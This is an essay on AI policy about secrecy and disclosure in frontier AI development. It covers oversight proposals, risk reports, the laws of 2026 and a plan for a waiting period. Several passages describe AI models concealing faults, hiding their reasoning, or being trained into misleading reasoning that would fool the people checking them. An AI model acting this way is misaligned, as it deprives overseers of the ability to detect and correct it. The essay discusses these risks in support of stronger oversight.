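Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to maintain the secrecy for as long as they can. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress partly for fear that it would lose its funding. While the secret lasted, only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

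He thinks the company's leaders would probably tell the White House about the project, even if they had bad intentions. A president who learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo thinks the danger comes from faults that an AI system conceals. Most faults don't stop people from noticing and repairing them, but a system more capable than its makers might have one that leads it to hide the problem, and a single such case could be catastrophic. He expects at least a few in a hurried and largely automated project. With so few people looking, he thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman AI that its makers wrongly trust and that is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the intended ones. Mills received reports of models hiding their reasoning, which fit this worry, although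 researchers did notice in those cases.

Even if the AI worked as intended, a handful of people would control it. They could use it to take over the government, or be tempted to do less extreme but still harmful things. Kokotajlo once hoped to prevent this by ensuring that responsible people built AGI first. He now thinks that even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

He has also changed his mind about openness. He used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder and cut corners on safety. He now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will learn of the milestones whether or not the American public is told, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. He therefore wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, though he wouldn't publish their weights.

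Kokotajlo's claim about rivals is the weakest part of his argument. OpenAI's reaction to the Navier–Stokes rumour suggests that even a company that is already racing can change its plans when it hears news. His claim about foreign governments is stronger, because they have the means and the motive to spy. If they find out anyway, secrecy mostly excludes people who might have checked the system for faults. He admits that he isn't confident in his conclusions.

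His argument is mainly about who gets to inspect a system, so it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. But a fast feedback loop would make the problem worse. Three months is a short time for a few dozen people to test one new model, and if progress were three times as fast as usual, nine months' worth of new abilities would arrive in that time.

### What outsiders can't check

Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and AI policy researcher Charlotte Stix describe companies' private development of AI as a serious threat to society in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025). In a post about the essay, Bengio (2025) summarized their argument that managing AI safely requires transparency and effective public oversight, including of models that companies use only internally.

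When a company keeps a model secret, outsiders have to take its word for what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and whether the model has caused any accidents. They also can't tell how much of the company's research the model does, so they can't judge whether the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is accelerating.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would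 have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement wasn't false, but it made a close and uncertain call sound fairly reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded, as Anthropic had, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have had little basis for asking whether they had.

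News reports also drop the qualifications attached to findings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, used a longer comparison period, and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up.

Letting evaluators inside doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended on the missing material. That is much more than the public usually gets, but other researchers still can't examine the evidence and reach their own view.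 This matters because much of the evidence was ambiguous, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, the best evidence of how quickly a laboratory is improving also contains clues to its techniques, and a company protecting those techniques will tend to hide some of its progress too.

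## Disclosing capabilities while withholding techniques

When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment but let METR publish its conclusions, the company was trying to tell the public about a risk without revealing its own methods to competitors. Some writers on AI policy want to make this a general rule, with developers keeping their techniques secret but disclosing their plans, their safety findings and their models' capabilities to the public, a government or vetted outsiders.

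### Bostrom's case for partial openness

Bostrom treats openness as a set of separate choices, since a developer can often be open about one thing without revealing much about another. He most favours sharing safety techniques and risk analysis, provided this doesn't give away too much else. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on what a system can do. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they are also more likely to work on safety, since its benefits go to everyone and bring the developer little profit. An unusually conscientious group might do better without outsiders, but Bostrom notes that most groups will think they are unusually conscientious.

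He also favours openness about a project's goals and governance. He suggests that developers own shares in one another or run joint research ventures, so that rivals have a stake in the leader's success. A neutral body that they all trust could monitor each developer's progress and help them coordinate.

His answer on science and source code depends on timing. Ideas published long before advanced AI arrives would have spread anyway by the time they matter, so a developer could publish openly at first and stop later. But a company that can stop at any time can't use openness as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. OpenAI's history illustrates this problem fairly well.

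Bostrom says openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps society prepare and helps a government see when to step in, perhaps by taking over a project. But in the race model, developers who can see a close rival take fewer precautions. A developer could show its results only to chosen audiences, but people disagree about whom to choose. Technocrats worry about a public row like the one over genetically modified crops in Europe, while supporters of direct democracy don't want programmers and executives to settle the matter among themselves.

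### Kokotajlo's remedies

In the AI Futures Project's essay on secret AGI, Kokotajlo proposes much wider disclosure than Bostrom does, so that more than a few dozen people would check an AGI for faults. He would begin by asking chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret, if it turns out to be possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. The conditional wording makes the promise easy for executives who think a secret project is impossible.

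Reporting rules would then make the promise hard to break unnoticed:

- Once a company's models reach agreed benchmark scores, it posts its best internal results on a public leaderboard.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company is still using internally.
- The company publishes a *safety case*, a written argument that it isn't endangering the public, and keeps it up to date. Employees can criticise it in public without clearing their posts first.

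Kokotajlo expects these measures to put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for faults. That is plausible if it refers to the number of people, since 10,000 people is 200 times as many as 50. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would first hear from a much more representative range of people.

Misuse is a worry because safety researchers sometimes need a version of a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and their requests are hard to tell from an attacker's. A company could cap each researcher's usage, have another AI screen the conversations, and have people read a small sample. Giving access to ten thousand vetted researchers is also much less risky than giving it to millions of customers.

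The worry that disclosure would speed up every developer is harder to answer. Rivals can learn from leaderboard results which research directions work, and the results help them raise money. A rival could also train its own model on the answers that researchers receive. Usage caps help prevent this. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. At 100 questions a day, one researcher would need 22 years to collect that many answers, but a rival with 100 accounts would need only 80 days.

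Kokotajlo doubts that rivals could race much harder or that secrecy would keep much from foreign spies. He adds that a safety case contains little that would help anyone race. But a smaller American company probably has nothing like a state's intelligence service. Sharing could also help reckless developers most if the companies that guard their secrets best are also the most careful about safety. On the other hand, people in the industry often have a good idea of what their competitors are doing, while politicians can dismiss the same information as hype until a credible source confirms it.

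### One breakthrough and five audiences

Suppose that Alder, the smaller of the two invented laboratories, finds its tenfold method in January. Its score rises from 100 to 1,000, and Birch's stays at 400. Alder keeps the method secret but reports the result in stages:

| When | Who hears | What they learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Evaluators working inside Alder | Test results, safeguards and probably the method | Challenge Alder's safety decisions |
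| Week 2 | A regulator | Test results, risk assessment and security plans | Stop internal use, if the law allows it |
| Month 1 | Vetted defenders | Weaknesses that the model can exploit | Repair them |
| Month 2 | Outside safety researchers | How the model behaves, through monitored access | Look for faults that Alder missed |
| Month 3 | The public, including Birch | The score and the safety case | Press for new rules or, in Birch's case, look for the method |

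Suppose Birch wouldn't look for the method without this news and would need a year to find it. Birch then has the method in month 15, and its larger cluster raises the best score from 1,000 to 4,000. If Alder had told nobody until it released a product in month 12, Birch would have found the method in month 24. Telling the public nine months earlier therefore shortens Alder's lead by nine months, which it might have spent on safety work. Telling defenders early gives them 11 more months and doesn't shorten Alder's lead, as long as they don't tell Birch.

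If Birch had been searching since January, it would find the method in month 12 whatever Alder did, so warning the public early would not help Birch find it sooner. Kokotajlo thinks the world is close to this case. His critics think it is closer to the other case, and OpenAI's reaction to the Navier–Stokes rumour somewhat supports their view.

The staged version also depends on regulators and defenders keeping the secret, because if one of them tells Birch in month 1, Birch starts its search two months early. In Ding's model, confidential channels can increase reporting and reduce acceleration, but only if the reports stay secret.

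Partial disclosure of a private model's abilities can be useful, as a recent case shows. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. They could start work without having access to the models or knowing how Anthropic had trained them. Rivals also learned from the announcement that a model could find such an attack.

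### When a result gives away the method

Disclosing a capability while withholding the technique works only if people can't infer the technique from the capability. If Alder publishes a score of 1,000, Birch can often tell whether the gain came from more chips or better methods, because outsiders can often estimate the size of a data centre. A score of 1,000 from 100 units of computing power means that the methods have become ten times as efficient. Alder could instead say only that its model had passed a threshold of 500. Birch would then know less precisely how large the gain was, but learning that it was at least fivefold would probably still be enough for Birch to start looking for the technique.

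A demonstration may reveal more than a benchmark score does. If a model got steadily better at an unfamiliar job over several weeks, competitors would conclude that its developer had found a way for models to keep learning. They still wouldn't know how to build such a model, but they could stop working on approaches that were unlikely to produce one.

Safety findings can reveal techniques too. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because staff can read the model's reasoning. A critic will want to know whether training has taught the model to write misleading reasoning, and a full answer may require describing the training. Omitting that description protects the technique but weakens the safety case. Evaluators inside the company can examine both the training and the safety case, but they then know the technique and might later work for a competitor.

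A company that decides for itself what counts as a technique can also withhold embarrassing facts by calling them techniques. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in his September essay, writing that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (cited in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### What the law requires in December 2026

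Existing laws partly follow this split between disclosing capabilities and withholding techniques. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with rules abroad and finds four recurring measures: a safety framework, publication of that framework, an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. Developers often publish the framework with parts blacked out.

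California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but only once they make it available to outsiders. While a model is still internal, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Those summaries and reports of serious incidents are exempt from public-records requests, and developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish.

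Under these rules, California officials should hear about the dangers of Alder's internal model within a few months. The public might hear nothing until release, and no rule would require Alder to post its scores, as Kokotajlo's leaderboard would. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

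New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its rules on internal models and confidential reports are probably similar to California's, since legislators used that law as their template.

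The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, a company that signs gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the European market. The office must protect any trade secrets in the report, and the public gets a summary at most. The code also expects companies to assess risks during development. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the market, so a developer that keeps a model purely for its own research can largely avoid the Act.

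None of these rules requires developers to tell the public promptly what an internal model can do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would go further than California's and New York's by requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators.

### Amodei's November outline

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out a fuller plan. It proposes basing legislation on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and limits on the pace of the whole industry.

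Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that under the plan, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block internal use as well as commercial release. Evaluators would work inside each company, as Amodei had proposed in September. Amodei also wants strong security for "algorithmic secrets", so the plan comes close to fully combining disclosure of capabilities with secrecy about techniques.

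The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This principle wouldn't stop the company from selling the model in the meantime, provided it had passed the other tests, so the public could get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to improve future ones. Hidden feedback loops are possible when the order is reversed and a company uses a model to improve its successors before releasing it.

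A short wait before using a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose they work at twice the ordinary pace with the old model and would work at 2.5 times the ordinary pace with the new one. A 60-day wait then leaves them 30 days of ordinary progress behind, which they can make up in 12 days with the new model. The delay becomes substantial only when the wait recurs with one model after another.

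Two estimates allow for this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
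| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

Because the estimates share a model, their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps. To catch this, evaluators would need to see how the company uses its models day to day, and a regulator would have to decide when many small steps add up to a large one.

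Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed the first phase of training its next model by six weeks, but Lifland thinks this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued. He supports risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. But he believes making the risk very small would take years of slower progress. That is longer than America's lead over China allows, so he thinks it would need an international agreement.

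### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that testing and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, and that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

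The point about fixed costs is sound, since a $5 million audit (an invented figure) is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but takes half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. How much this weakens Amodei's plan depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. He addresses the plan to frontier companies, and a threshold like California's would exempt most small firms. Some safety advocates would dislike that exemption, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

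According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told the companies in September to slow down voluntarily if they wanted to. He argued for product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes, instead of an approval system. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it isn't enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, saying that liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

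Secrecy makes it harder to hold developers liable. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and the victim needs evidence of what the company did wrong. If the model was never released, the company may hold nearly all of that evidence. Liability also doesn't alert governments to a sudden capability jump unless fear of lawsuits persuades the developer to disclose it.

Congress hadn't passed any of this by early December. The voluntary accord that the leading laboratories signed at the White House on 29 September also encouraged the use of embedded evaluators. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, though a political scientist quoted by Stanton expects the administration to veto it.

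### The antitrust problem

Until there is a law, companies that want to slow down together risk breaking competition rules. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported their claim that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting slower development, had made an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

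The danger to competition depends on what companies share and with whom. If Alder tells Birch about a fault in a common safety method, both can still compete as hard as before. If they exchange release dates and agree to postpone a stronger product, customers may get a worse choice or pay more, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Unfortunately, a developer most needs to know its rivals' plans and pace before it can safely hold back.

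Companies can avoid some of the risk by reporting separately to a regulator or an independent evaluator, who could confirm that each was keeping its own commitments without passing on its plans to the others. Bostrom's neutral monitor could work this way. But a monitor that told every company when to speed up or slow down might seem to be organising a cartel, unless a law gave it that job.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for safety talks but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share safety findings, but it probably couldn't authorise a joint limit on capability. A statutory waiting period would avoid much of the problem, because each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need its rivals' agreement.
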